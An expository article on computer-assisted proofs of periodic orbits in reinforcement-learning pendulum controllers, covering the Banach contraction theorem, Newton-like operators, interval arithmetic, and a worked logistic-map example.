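# Proving periodic orbits of reinforcement learning controllers with the Banach contraction theorem: what the proofs guarantee and what they leave open

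## Learned controllers, periodic orbits and the contraction theorem

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, is a function that takes the state of a system and returns an action. A training algorithm runs the policy many times, usually in a simulator, collects a numerical reward at every step, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Some policies are deep neural networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Others are small networks of about ten neurons, or symbolic controllers, which are short algebraic formulas. Because people can read these formulas, researchers often fit them to imitate a deep network.

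Training alone does not guarantee how a system will behave afterwards. The usual check is to run the trained policy from many starting states and average the results. A newer approach, borrowed from pure mathematics, uses a computer to prove, accounting for rounding errors, that a given policy drives its system around a particular cycle forever. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) proved that such cycles exist for controllers of two textbook systems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They gave what they believe is the first proof of this kind for a deep network. Many of the cycles are undesirable because the pendulum never settles upright. The proofs use a theorem about maps that shrink distances, published by Stefan Banach in 1922.

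### How a policy and a simulator make one map

The pendulum is a rod on a hinge with a small motor. Its state is a pair of numbers: the angle θ, which is zero when the rod points straight up, and the angular speed ω. With the standard constants (length 1, mass 1, gravity 10) the angular acceleration is

15 sin θ + 3u,

where u is the torque of the motor. The benchmark that most researchers use, Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, limits the torque to between −2 and 2 and the speed to between −8 and 8. The target is the upright position at rest. Full torque adds 6 to the acceleration and gravity up to 15, so no policy can simply push a hanging pendulum to the top. It has to swing the rod back and forth first.

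A simulator turns this law into steps by means of an integrator, a numerical rule with a fixed time interval h. One step of the explicit Euler rule uses only old values:

new θ = θ + hω

new ω = ω + h(15 sin θ + 3u)

The semi-implicit Euler rule updates the speed first and then moves the angle with the updated speed:

new ω = ω + h(15 sin θ + 3u)

new θ = θ + h(new ω)

Under both rules, the simulator clips the torque and the new speed to their limits. The standard benchmark uses the semi-implicit rule with h = 0.05.

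A made-up policy, u = −10θ − 2ω with θ between −π and π, pushes against any lean and brakes any motion. If the rod starts at rest at θ = 0.1, the torque is −1, the acceleration is 15 sin 0.1 − 3 = −1.5025, and the new speed is −0.0751. Explicit Euler leaves the angle at 0.1 because it uses the old speed, which was zero. Semi-implicit Euler uses the new speed and moves the angle to 0.0962.

Once the policy is fixed, the current state determines the next one. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write this closed-loop map as f(s) = T(s, π(s)), where π is the policy and T is the simulator's rule for the next state. The map includes the integrator and the step size, so changing either gives a different map even if the policy stays the same. For this to hold, the policy must be deterministic. Xu and Tran (2025),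 in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that sampled its motor voltage from a normal distribution, then used only the mean when they moved the controller to a laboratory cart.

### Fixed points, cycles and what surrounds them

A fixed point is a state that a map sends to itself. For example, the map x → x/2 + 1 has the fixed point 2. The pendulum has five fixed points under the made-up policy. One is upright, and the other four are at θ = ±0.41 and θ = ±2.73, where gravity and full torque cancel exactly, so a rod at rest stays at rest. The two at ±2.73 are clearly failures, because the rod hangs 24 degrees from straight down with the motor at its limit.

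A periodic orbit is a finite cycle of states that the map repeats forever. A standard example is the map x → 3.2x(1 − x), which sends 0.5130 to 0.7995 and 0.7995 back to 0.5130. For the pendulum, angles that differ by a full turn count as the same position, so a rod that keeps going over the top can also be on a periodic orbit. An orbit is persistent if it always stays more than a set distance from the target, and these are the orbits that concern safety engineers.

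Whether anyone would see such an orbit depends on what happens to nearby states. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) gives the usual definitions. An orbit is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as one likes, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable, or attracting, if nearby trajectories also converge to it. In the example just given, a trajectory starting at 0.5 reaches 0.512 after one round of the cycle and 0.5129 after two, and converges to 0.5130. The pendulum also shows stability without attraction. Under semi-implicit Euler, a rod released near θ = 2.73 swings around that angle without settling on it or escaping. Under explicit Euler, the same swings grow by about 1.7 percent per step.

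The region of attraction of a fixed point or orbit is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it. For the map x → x², the region of attraction of 0 is every number strictly between −1 and 1. The made-up policy brings a rod that starts at rest at an angle of 0.1 to upright, and after 50 steps of explicit Euler the angle and speed are both below 0.001. A rod at rest at the fixed point near 2.73 never moves, so it is outside the region of attraction of the upright position.

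These proofs must account for rounding errors. Computers work in binary, where even 1/10 has an endless expansion, so ordinary calculations carry small errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it, and after every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. So [1, 2] + [3, 5] gives [4, 7], and 1/10 becomes a very thin interval around its true value. The intervals can grow faster than the quantities they contain. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], a naive computation of x − x returns [−1, 1], even though the true value is 0.

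### Why a high average return does not settle the matter

The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which lasts 200 steps in the pendulum task. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), so it is never above zero. If the rod is stuck at θ = 2.73 with full torque, the reward is −7.46 per step and the return is about −1,490.

An average return can hide a case like this one. If a policy returns −150 from 99 starts out of 100 and −1,500 from the last, its mean return is −163.5, which is only 13.5 below −150. Returns already vary a good deal between starts, because a rod that begins near the top needs little movement and one that begins near the bottom has to swing up, so a difference of 13.5 is easy to attribute to chance.

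The test also starts from a limited set of states. Gymnasium draws the starting angle from the full circle but the starting speed only from −1 to 1, although speeds up to 8 are possible. Episodes never start in the other seven eighths of the state space, so states there are tested only if an episode happens to pass through them. Each episode also ends after ten simulated seconds, which is too short to distinguish a slow recovery from a motion that never ends.

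Xu and Tran used a far smaller set of starting states. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart, starting every attempt within 0.08 of the balanced state in each of the four variables, and stopped training when a controller kept the pendulum up for 20 seconds in 95 percent of attempts. They trained one controller on a simplified linear model of the machine. When they simulated that controller on a more detailed model, the cart ran past the 0.2-metre limit used in training.

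Nasir and Zenati used better sampling to find flaws in policies that looked successful by reward alone. They run a policy from many random starts, make a histogram of where it ends up, and treat dense spots away from the goal as possible traps. They then restart the simulation from each spot and count how often it still reaches the goal. But the histogram covers only the sampled starts, and a small trap can lie between them. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that mean return is uncorrelated with the presence of periodic orbits, which is a strong claim to base on experiments with two small benchmarks. Even without experiments, we know that an average over finitely many short episodes rules out almost nothing about how the policy behaves from the starts it missed.

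### The Banach contraction theorem

A contraction is a map f that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor: there is a number α below 1 such that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ α·d(x, y) for all x and y, where d is the distance. The theorem, as Krame Kadurha (2024), in *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, states it, concerns a contraction that sends a complete space into itself. Complete means that the space has no missing points for a sequence to close in on. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, repeated application leads to it from every start, and after n steps the remaining distance is at most

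αⁿ/(1 − α) · d(x₀, x₁),

where x₀ is the start and x₁ the state after one step.

The proof uses the fact that each step is at most α times as long as the one before. The remaining steps therefore add up to no more than a geometric series, whose sum is the bound above. The sequence converges to a point in the space because the space is complete, and that point is a fixed point because the map is continuous. The map cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

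The map x → x/2 + 1 on the real line is a contraction with α = 1/2. Starting at 0, it produces the sequence 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, which converges to 2. After four steps the error bound is (1/16)/(1/2) · 1 = 0.125, which in this example equals the actual distance to 2. After ten steps the bound is below 0.002. The theorem is useful for computation because the bound can be calculated from the first step and α, without knowing the fixed point.

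The contraction theorem needs all of its conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the map x → x/2 on the numbers above 0 and up to 1. It halves all distances but has no fixed point, because the sequence approaches 0, which is not in the set. The map x → x/2 + 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 fails because it sends 1 outside the interval. Shrinking every distance is not enough either. On the numbers from 1 upwards, x → x + 1/x brings any two points closer together but moves every point to the right, so it has no fixed point. The theorem does not apply because no single factor below 1 works for all pairs. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) makes the same point about derivatives, where a small derivative at the fixed point alone is not enough because the theorem needs one bound below 1 on a whole ball.

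### Which map contracts

Papers on reinforcement learning apply this theorem to three quite different maps, and the word "converges" means something different each time.

The most familiar contraction is the Bellman operator. It acts on a table Q that lists, for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ below 1. It replaces each entry with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected best entry at the next state. Taking an average or a maximum cannot widen the largest gap between two tables, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that applying the operator repeatedly converges to the correct table, with an error that falls like γᵏ after k rounds. With γ = 0.99, about 690 rounds cut the error by a factor of 1,000. The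 result assumes finite sets of states and actions and a fully known model, so it does not cover a deep network controlling a pendulum.

Even where the Bellman operator is a contraction, this guarantees only that the value estimates converge, not that the system's state does. For example, if a system has two states and a single action that always switches between them, the values converge while the state alternates forever.

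If the closed-loop map is itself a contraction, the theorem does show where the system ends up. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states that a contracting system whose rule does not change over time has a single equilibrium, and that the system converges to it exponentially fast from every starting state. Such a system cannot have a longer cycle, because two different states on the cycle would have to get closer together every round and yet return to where they started.

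This is the strongest conclusion of the three and the hardest to get. The made-up pendulum policy has five fixed points, so its closed-loop map is not a contraction on the whole state space under any distance. Near upright, every state converges, but the map is still not a contraction under the ordinary distance. The step computed earlier took the state from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, −0.0751), and its distance from the target rose from 0.100 to 0.125 because the pendulum has to pick up speed to come back. A proof therefore needs a region that the system never leaves and a distance chosen to suit the system.

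Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a second neural network to supply such a distance. For a pendulum under a neural network controller, modeled with explicit Euler steps of h = 0.05, a verification program then proved contraction on about 89 percent of the known region of attraction. With one fixed quadratic distance, they got no usable region.

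The proofs of periodic orbits use a Newton-like operator, x → x − A·G(x), instead of either of these maps. Here x is a list of states that is a candidate for the complete cycle, and G(x) lists the differences between each state and the image of the one before it. If these differences are all zero, the list is a periodic orbit. The matrix A is an approximate inverse of the derivative of G. A computer can check from a few bounds whether the operator contracts on a small ball around a numerical candidate. If it does, exactly one true orbit lies in that ball.

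Applying the operator again improves a guess about the cycle but does not move the pendulum, so its convergence does not show whether the pendulum ever approaches the cycle. For example, the map f(x) = 2x − 1 has a fixed point at 1 and doubles the distance from 1 at every step. Yet with G(x) = x − f(x) = 1 − x and A = −0.9, the Newton-like operator is x → 0.1x + 0.9, a contraction that cuts the distance from 1 to a tenth at every step. Alonso Mozo and colleagues used this method to prove the existence of more than 8,000 periodic orbits of the map x → μx(1 − x), for various values of μ, and most of these orbits are unstable.

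### Five claims behind a guarantee

A full guarantee for a trained controller takes five separate claims, and each needs its own proof or evidence.

1. An orbit exists. The cycle on the screen is a true cycle of the closed-loop map and not a product of rounding. The fixed point at upright counts as the simplest case.

2. The orbit attracts nearby states. The made-up policy has a rest state at θ = 0.41 just as surely as it has one at upright, but the slightest push sends the rod away from it.

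3. A stated region is drawn to the orbit. "Nearby" might mean a thousandth of a radian. An engineer needs a set of starts with numbers on it, large enough to include the ones the machine will meet.

4. No other lasting behaviour is harmful. A proof about the starts around upright leaves the rod that swings around θ = 2.73 untouched. This claim covers everything outside the proved region, so no list of known orbits can establish it, however long.

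5. The real machine behaves like the map. A machine moves in continuous time, with friction, delay and imperfect sensors. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) gives a case in which cutting a continuous system into steps changes its long-run behaviour in kind, and warns that a model can track the true motion well over short times and still have attractors that the true system lacks.

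## How to prove that a periodic orbit exists

A simulation that keeps returning to the same states does not prove that a periodic orbit exists. For example, the map x → x + 10⁻²⁰ has no fixed point because it changes every number. But a computer that works to sixteen digits adds 10⁻²⁰ to 1 and gets 1 again, so the simulated state never changes. Rounding can hide a slow drift in a simulated pendulum in the same way, so that its motion seems to repeat.

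The proof uses the simulation only for a good initial guess. Alonso Mozo and colleagues turn the search for an orbit into the search for a zero of a map and find an approximate zero by ordinary numerical methods. They then use interval arithmetic to check that a Newton-like operator contracts near it, which is the only step that has to be rigorous.

### The orbit as a zero of one map

Let f be the closed-loop map. For a cycle of p states, the list is x = (x₀, x₁, …, xₚ₋₁), and the map G that compares each state with the image of the one before it is

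G(x) = (x₀ − f(xₚ₋₁), x₁ − f(x₀), …, xₚ₋₁ − f(xₚ₋₂))

A pendulum state consists of two numbers, so p states give 2p equations in 2p unknowns. Cyranka and colleagues proved pendulum orbits with up to 1,870 states, or 3,740 equations. If the rod goes over the top, its angle after one round of the orbit is the starting angle plus a full turn, so Cyranka and colleagues add 2πj to the angle in the first difference, where j is the number of counter-clockwise turns.

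Newton's method then improves the guess. At each step it replaces G by its best linear approximation and solves that instead:

next x = x − DG(x)⁻¹ G(x)

Here DG is the matrix of partial derivatives of G. Near an isolated zero, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step. Alonso Mozo and colleagues treat slower convergence as a warning that the proof may fail.

This stage produces an approximate zero x̄ and a matrix A that approximately inverts DG(x̄). Both come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

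### Three bounds and a radius

The Newton-like operator is T(x) = x − A·G(x). It resembles Newton's method but keeps the same matrix A throughout. The proof needs three numbers, which a computer obtains with interval arithmetic:

‖A·G(x̄)‖ ≤ Y

‖I − A·DG(x̄)‖ ≤ Z1

‖A·(DG(x) − DG(x̄))‖ ≤ Z2·‖x − x̄‖ for every x within R of x̄

The double bars around a vector denote its length, and those around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. I is the identity matrix. Y bounds the length of the first step that T takes from the guess, so it is small when the guess is good. Z1 measures the error in the inverse and would be zero for an exact one. Z2 limits how quickly the derivative changes within a trial ball of radius R. The proof succeeds if some radius r, no larger than R, satisfies

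Y + Z1·r + ½·Z2·r² ≤ r and Z1 + Z2·r < 1.

The second inequality makes T a contraction. The derivative of T at x is I − A·DG(x), and its size is at most Z1 plus Z2 times the distance from x to x̄. Inside the ball of radius r this is at most Z1 + Z2·r, so T multiplies the distance between any two points in the ball by at most Z1 + Z2·r.

The first inequality ensures that T maps the ball into itself. T moves the centre by at most Y. Along the straight line from the centre to a point at distance r, the bound on the derivative rises linearly from Z1 to Z1 + Z2·r, so its average is Z1 + ½·Z2·r. The distance between the images of the point and the centre is therefore at most r times this average. Adding Y to this bound gives the left side of the inequality, so the point's image is at most r from the centre.

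By the Banach theorem, T has exactly one fixed point x in the ball, where A·G(x) = 0. This implies G(x) = 0 if A is invertible. Since Z1 < 1, the matrix A·DG(x̄) differs from the identity by less than 1. Any matrix that close to the identity is invertible, so A·DG(x̄) is invertible, and therefore A is too. Hence G(x) = 0, and the fixed point is a true periodic orbit.

### A period-2 orbit worked out in numbers

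Alonso Mozo and colleagues demonstrate the method on f(x) = 3.2x(1 − x), starting from a guess with only two digits, (0.51, 0.79). The map is

G(x₀, x₁) = (x₀ − f(x₁), x₁ − f(x₀)).

Since f(0.51) = 0.79968 and f(0.79) = 0.53088, G at the guess is (−0.02088, −0.00968). The slope of f is 3.2(1 − 2x), which is −0.064 at 0.51 and −1.856 at 0.79. This gives the derivative and its approximate inverse:

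| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| DG(x̄) | 1, 1.856 | 0.064, 1 |
| A | 1.1348, −2.1062 | −0.0726, 1.1348 |

Multiplying A by G(x̄) gives (−0.00331, −0.00947). In the guide, the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so Y = 0.01278. The size of a matrix is then the largest such sum over its columns, which for A is 2.1062 + 1.1348 = 3.2410. The slope of f changes by 6.4 for each unit of x, so Z2 = 6.4 × 3.2410 = 20.74. This rate is constant, so the example needs no trial ball. Interval arithmetic gives Z1 < 7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

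For r = 1/64 = 0.015625, which a binary computer stores exactly, the left side of the first inequality is 0.01278 + 0.00253 = 0.01531, which is below r. The contraction factor Z1 + Z2·r is 0.324, which is below 1. Both conditions hold, so a true orbit exists within 1/64 of the guess.

In this case a formula gives the orbit's two states exactly as (4.2 ± √0.84)/6.4, or about 0.51304 and 0.79946. Their total distance from the guess is 0.0125, so the guaranteed error bound is only a quarter larger than the actual error.

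Every radius from 0.01516 to just under 0.0482 passes the test. Hungria, Lessard and Mireles James explain in *Rigorous Numerics for Analytic Solutions of Differential Equations* that the smallest ball gives the tightest error bound and the largest shows how isolated the solution is. Here, no other pair of states within 0.0482 of the guess forms a closed cycle.

The guide lists the rows of its matrix A in the opposite order to its two equations. Multiplying them as printed gives 0.056 instead of 0.0128, and then no radius passes the test. A mistake in A can make a proof fail, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the bounds measure how well the chosen A works.

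More Newton steps tighten the enclosure. One step from (0.51, 0.79) cuts the distance to the orbit from 0.0125 to 0.00028, and a second brings it below 0.000001. Alonso Mozo and colleagues started from an approximation with about fifteen digits and got an error bound of order 10⁻¹².

### Making sure the period is not shorter

A zero of G is a list of states that repeats after p steps, but it may repeat sooner. For example, the fixed point 0.6875 of the same logistic map, listed twice, is also a zero of the two-state G. The enclosure in the worked example rules this out, since its intervals for x₀ (0.494 to 0.526) and x₁ (0.774 to 0.806) do not overlap.

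For longer orbits, the guide's printed condition is that no point lies in the enclosures of all p states. This is too weak to rule out a shorter period. If we list the period-2 orbit twice, as 0.513, 0.799, 0.513, 0.799, the four enclosures have no common point, but the period is still 2. Requiring every pair of enclosures to be disjoint works.

Because the true period divides p, we only need to compare the first state with the state p/q steps later, for each prime q that divides p. In a 28-state list, these are the states 14 and 4 steps later. A pendulum orbit that goes over the top exactly once needs no comparison. If the list repeated a shorter cycle k > 1 times, its number of full turns would be a multiple of k, so it could not be 1.

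The uniqueness result applies only to lists of p states inside the ball. For example, at μ = 3.5 the map x → μx(1 − x) has a period-2 orbit through 0.429 and 0.857, and a period-4 orbit that alternates around it, through 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and 0.875. A proof about lists of two states does not show whether the period-4 orbit exists.

### Why every state is an unknown

The obvious alternative has far fewer unknowns. Apply f to the first state p times, and look for a state x with x = fᵖ(x). *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* does this with an older tool, the interval Newton operator. For a function G of one variable and an interval X around a point c, the operator is

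N = c − G(c)/G′(X),

where G′(X) is an interval containing every slope of G on X. *Rigorous numerics for a singular perturbation problem* (2019) gives the rule for reading the result, provided that zero is not among the slopes. If N lies strictly inside X, there is exactly one zero in X. If N and X do not overlap, there is none.

Both outcomes occur when we look for fixed points of f(x) = 3.2x(1 − x), using G(x) = x − f(x). On X = [0.65, 0.75] with c = 0.7, N is about [0.6857, 0.6893], which lies inside X, so X contains exactly one fixed point. On X = [0.5, 0.6] with c = 0.55, N is about [0.697, 0.792], which does not overlap X, so X contains no fixed point, which a failed contraction test could not have proved.

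*Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) reports existence proofs using the composed map for 77.7 percent of the suspected orbits, with periods from 3 to 78 and a median of 17. Long orbits are hard for this approach because repeated applications of f can magnify small errors. For x → 4x(1 − x), the product of the slopes along almost any cycle of period n has absolute value 2ⁿ. At that rate, an initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow to about 10⁸ over 80 steps, far more than the width of the interval from 0 to 1 that contains all the map's states.

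In two or more dimensions, interval arithmetic also loses precision through the wrapping effect. It stores a set of states as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the map tilts the box, the computer has to enclose it in a larger upright box. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square √2 times as wide. After eight such turns, the original square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

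Smaller rotations widen the box more over a full turn. If each step rotates the state by 0.05 radians, one turn takes about 126 steps and makes the box about 400 times wider. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, name the wrapping effect and the dependency problem as the two main sources of overestimation in interval computations. The earlier example x − x showed the dependency problem.

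When every state is an unknown, each row of G applies f only once, to one thin box. The next row starts from its own thin box, so the widening does not build up. The matrix A accounts for how an error at one state affects the others. This is why Alonso Mozo and colleagues could prove orbits with periods up to 80, even orbits that repel nearby trajectories.

The same idea works for systems in continuous time. *Rigorous numerics for a singular perturbation problem* places a series of cross-sections along one cycle and uses 179 Poincaré maps to carry the state from each cross-section to the next. It combines these maps into one system of equations and uses the interval Newton test to prove that the cycle exists.

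Deep networks make the wrapping effect worse because each layer adds another composition. Cyranka and colleagues could not compute rigorous penalty totals along long, non-repeating motions of a cart and pole controlled by a deep network. They attribute this to the long episodes and the width of the network, whose layers have 400 and 300 units. They did not have this problem with periodic orbits under the same network, because they did not have to follow the motion from a single starting box.

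### Precision, norm and trial ball

Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, or about sixteen decimal digits, which is usually enough to find x̄ and A. Computing A instead as an exact inverse enclosed in intervals would make Z1 zero, but Alonso Mozo and colleagues consider the gain too small to justify the extra work.

Following a motion step by step can require much more precision than an orbit proof, which avoids the long chain of steps. In one pendulum example, Cyranka and colleagues needed at least 163 binary digits (about 49 decimal digits) to enclose 1,000 steps.

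A computer does not store a typed constant such as 3.2 exactly, so the program also has to build an interval from 32/10. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, use a Julia library that labels a result "not guaranteed" if an unprotected number, such as a plain 3.2, has entered the calculation.

Some proofs use a simpler test, with a single bound Z on the size of I − A·DG(x) over the whole trial ball of radius R. The test passes if Z < 1 and Y/(1 − Z) ≤ R. R must be large enough for the ball to contain the true orbit, but small enough that the derivative does not vary too much within it.

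Hénot and Takayasu set R to about 10Y. In their first example, a rest state of a three-variable system, Y was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and Z stayed below 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the test passed easily. For the rough guess (0.51, 0.79), the same rule would give R = 0.128 and Z = 2.65, so the test would fail. Cyranka and colleagues start with a trial radius of 10⁻⁴ and reduce it if necessary.

With this guess, the simpler test fails for every trial radius R when we measure vectors by the sum of their entries. The test requires Y ≤ R(1 − 20.74R), but Y is 0.01278 and the right side never exceeds 0.01206. If we keep the same orbit and guess but measure vectors by their largest entry, as Cyranka and colleagues do, Y drops to 0.00947. A trial radius of 1/64 then passes and gives an error bound of 0.0140.

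A failed test therefore leaves the question open, as Loh and Mireles James (2026) note about their own certificates in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*. They also warn that notation differs. Their Z2 is half the one used here, so it would be 10.37 in the logistic example. Cyranka and colleagues write Z0 for the error of the inverse and Z2 for the total change of the derivative over the trial ball, which would be 0.324 there for a radius of 1/64.

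Interval arithmetic protects against rounding errors, but not against programming mistakes in the bounds. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, reduce this risk with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step against a small trusted core. They formalized the general theorem, and their program checks the numerical inequalities for each example. Their examples include solutions of the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system, but no learned controllers.

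### Clipping edges and ReLU kinks

The argument assumes that G has a derivative throughout the ball, which is often false for controllers. Simulators clip torques and speeds, which creates kinks at the limits. Many networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so they have a kink at zero.

The made-up pendulum policy, u = −10θ − 2ω, shows the problem. At θ = 0.2 and ω = 0, it gives a torque of exactly −2, the limit. The torque changes by −10 per radian if the rod leans slightly less, but stays at −2, with a slope of 0, if it leans slightly more. Any ball around this state therefore contains states with each slope.

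A state near the edge of the clipped region causes no difficulty if the ball around it is small enough not to cross the edge. At θ = 0.201, the policy's output before clipping is −2.01, which is beyond the torque limit. If the angle and the speed each vary by at most 10⁻⁴, the output stays beyond the limit and the slope of the clipped torque is 0 throughout the ball. If they vary by up to 10⁻², the ball crosses the edge. States well beyond a limit also cause no difficulty, because the clipped torque is constant around them.

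Ordinary software may not detect a kink. Most programs compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the code. At a ReLU kink, existing tools return some number between 0 and 1, as Laurel, Yang and colleagues point out, and a proof that relied on that number could be wrong.

Cyranka and colleagues' Julia code stops with an error if an input interval contains a point where the closed-loop map is undefined or has a kink. A calculation that finishes therefore also proves that the map is smooth on the whole ball. The check covers division by zero too, which matters for symbolic controllers. For example, one published pendulum formula divides by cos θ, which is zero when the rod is horizontal. An orbit can still step from one side of the horizontal position to the other, provided that none of its enclosures contains that position.

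The usual remedy is to shrink the trial ball, after refining the candidate if necessary. Shrinking the ball never works if the true orbit lies exactly on an edge. Laurel and colleagues discuss a more general derivative, the Clarke Jacobian, which includes every slope from 0 to 1 at a ReLU kink. In principle, a proof could use intervals containing all these slopes, since proving contraction requires only a bound on how much distances change. But the bounds would be looser, and a ReLU network with layers of 400 and 300 units has 700 possible kinks at every state of the cycle.

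### Nearly singular derivatives and cycles that do not close

The method also fails when DG is nearly singular, meaning that it maps some unit vector almost to zero. A then has very large entries, and Z2 grows with them. For a period-2 orbit of a one-variable map, the determinant of DG is 1 − f′(x₀)f′(x₁). The product f′(x₀)f′(x₁) is the orbit's multiplier, so DG is nearly singular when the multiplier is close to 1. In higher dimensions, DG is singular exactly when one of the orbit's multipliers equals 1.

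In the logistic family, the test quickly becomes harder as μ approaches 3 from above, where the two states of the period-2 orbit merge into a fixed point. As μ falls from 3.2 to 3.01, the multiplier rises from 0.16 to 0.96 and Z2 rises from about 21 to about 330. A guess with Y = 0.02 is good enough at μ = 3.2, but at μ = 3.01 Y has to be below about 0.0015. The test cannot succeed when the multiplier is exactly 1, because the conditions of the theorem imply that the derivative at the true zero is invertible, as Wang and colleagues prove.

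This problem arises in simulated machines. In continuous time, a cycle can start at any of its points, so shifting all the states slightly along the cycle gives another solution. In a simulator with a small time step, the shifted states are still nearly a solution, so one multiplier may be very close to 1.

The cycle may also never close after a whole number of steps. Cyranka and colleagues illustrate this with the harmonic oscillator, x″ = −x, whose state moves around a circle at one radian per second. In polar coordinates, explicit Euler keeps the radius fixed and adds h to the angle at each step. With h = 0.05, 126 steps overshoot a full turn by about 0.017 radians. No number of steps adds up to an exact number of full turns, because every multiple of 0.05 is rational and every nonzero multiple of 2π is irrational. The states therefore never repeat and gradually fill the circle.

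In this example, changing h slightly to 2π/126, about 0.04987, makes the cycle close after exactly 126 steps. Cyranka and colleagues let h vary when a proof with a fixed step size fails. They treat h as an unknown and add the equation η(x₀) = 0, where η is usually linear. This equation can, for instance, fix the angle of the first state, so that shifting the states along the cycle no longer gives another solution.

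Changing the step size does not always preserve a cycle. If we simulate the same oscillator with explicit Euler, using position and velocity as the state, each step of size h multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + h²). This factor exceeds 1 for every positive h, so the orbit never closes. With h = 0.05, the motion spirals outward by about 17 percent per turn.

Loh and Mireles James work directly with the differential equation, without time steps. They describe a cycle by its frequencies and treat the basic frequency as an unknown, with an extra equation to fix the starting point. For the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control with a time delay, they obtained Y ≤ 0.00042, an inverse error of 0.07 and, in the notation used here, a Z2 of 494. A radius of 0.0006 was enough to prove that a cycle exists, with a period between 46.710 and 46.752. After five Newton steps,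 the radius shrank to 1.2 × 10⁻¹².

If the time step h is left free, the orbit belongs to a slightly different closed-loop map from the one the user chose. The proof gives a narrow interval for the new h but does not establish an orbit at the original value. Cyranka and colleagues therefore mark in their pendulum tables whether the step size is exact for each orbit of their own controllers.

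## Searching for harmful orbits: the pendulum

An existence proof needs a numerical candidate, and a harmful cycle is hard to find by chance if few starting states lead to it. Cyranka and colleagues therefore search for the starting states from which a controller performs worst, then try to prove that the resulting motion repeats forever. They studied thirteen pendulum controllers: one deep network, one network of ten neurons, one formula that another group had published, and ten formulas of their own.

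### From a deep network to a short formula

To make their own controllers, they first trained a deep network with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on the usual semi-implicit simulator with h = 0.05. TD3 produces a deterministic policy and stores the states it visits in a replay buffer. They kept the version with the best return.

They then drew a random sample of states from the buffer and fitted simpler controllers to the network's actions in those states. They found the formulas by symbolic regression, an evolutionary search that mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. They allowed only addition, multiplication and division. Adding functions such as tanh made the formulas longer and left the returns about the same. The complexity k of a formula is its number of operations, and their ten formulas have k = 7, 9, 13, 17 or 19.

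A formula can imitate the network's actions closely and still control the pendulum badly. Right after the fit, the mean return was only −1,061. Cyranka and colleagues therefore adjusted the constants in each formula to maximize the return itself. They did this once by gradient descent through the simulator and once with CMA-ES, an optimizer that samples a cloud of candidates and repeatedly moves and reshapes the cloud around the best ones. With five complexities and two ways of tuning, this gave ten formulas, all produced using only the training simulator.

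### Searching for the worst start

The search for bad behaviour also uses CMA-ES. Here each candidate is a starting state, scored by its accumulated penalty, which for the pendulum is the return with its sign reversed. The examples that Cyranka and colleagues list come from runs of 1,000 steps, five times the normal episode length. After several searches, the program ranks the candidates by penalty. For each one, it uses Newton's method to look for a cycle near some stretch of the motion. If it finds a cycle, it tries to enclose it with the contraction test.

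The program also encloses the original motion step by step in interval arithmetic and checks that it stays away from the target. Cyranka and colleagues call such a motion a persistent solution, although the proof covers only a finite time. One of the k = 7 formulas has a persistent solution with a return of −7,527 over 1,000 steps of 0.0125 seconds, or 12.5 seconds in total. A longer simulation shows the rod close to settling upright at 17.8 seconds, though it would have looked permanently stuck during the first 12.5 seconds.

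The search favours heavily penalised motions, so it may also miss a mild cycle or one with a tiny region of attraction.

### The Landajuela controller

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, skip the imitation step for simple tasks. They train a recurrent neural network to write formulas and reward it for the ones that control well. They argue that short formulas are transparent and behave predictably, and report that theirs outperformed seven deep learning algorithms on average across eight benchmarks. Their pendulum formula is

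u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

Dividing by cos θ makes the speed term change sign with the rod's position. When the rod hangs low, cos θ is negative and the term pushes in the direction of motion, which swings the rod higher. Near the top, cos θ is positive and the term slows the rod. The constant 0.27 makes the rod settle about one degree away from upright.

In the training simulator, this formula does as well as the deep network. Cyranka and colleagues measured mean returns of −150 and −149 over 100 episodes. Under explicit Euler with the same step size, the formula's mean return falls to −703, while the deep network's is −138.

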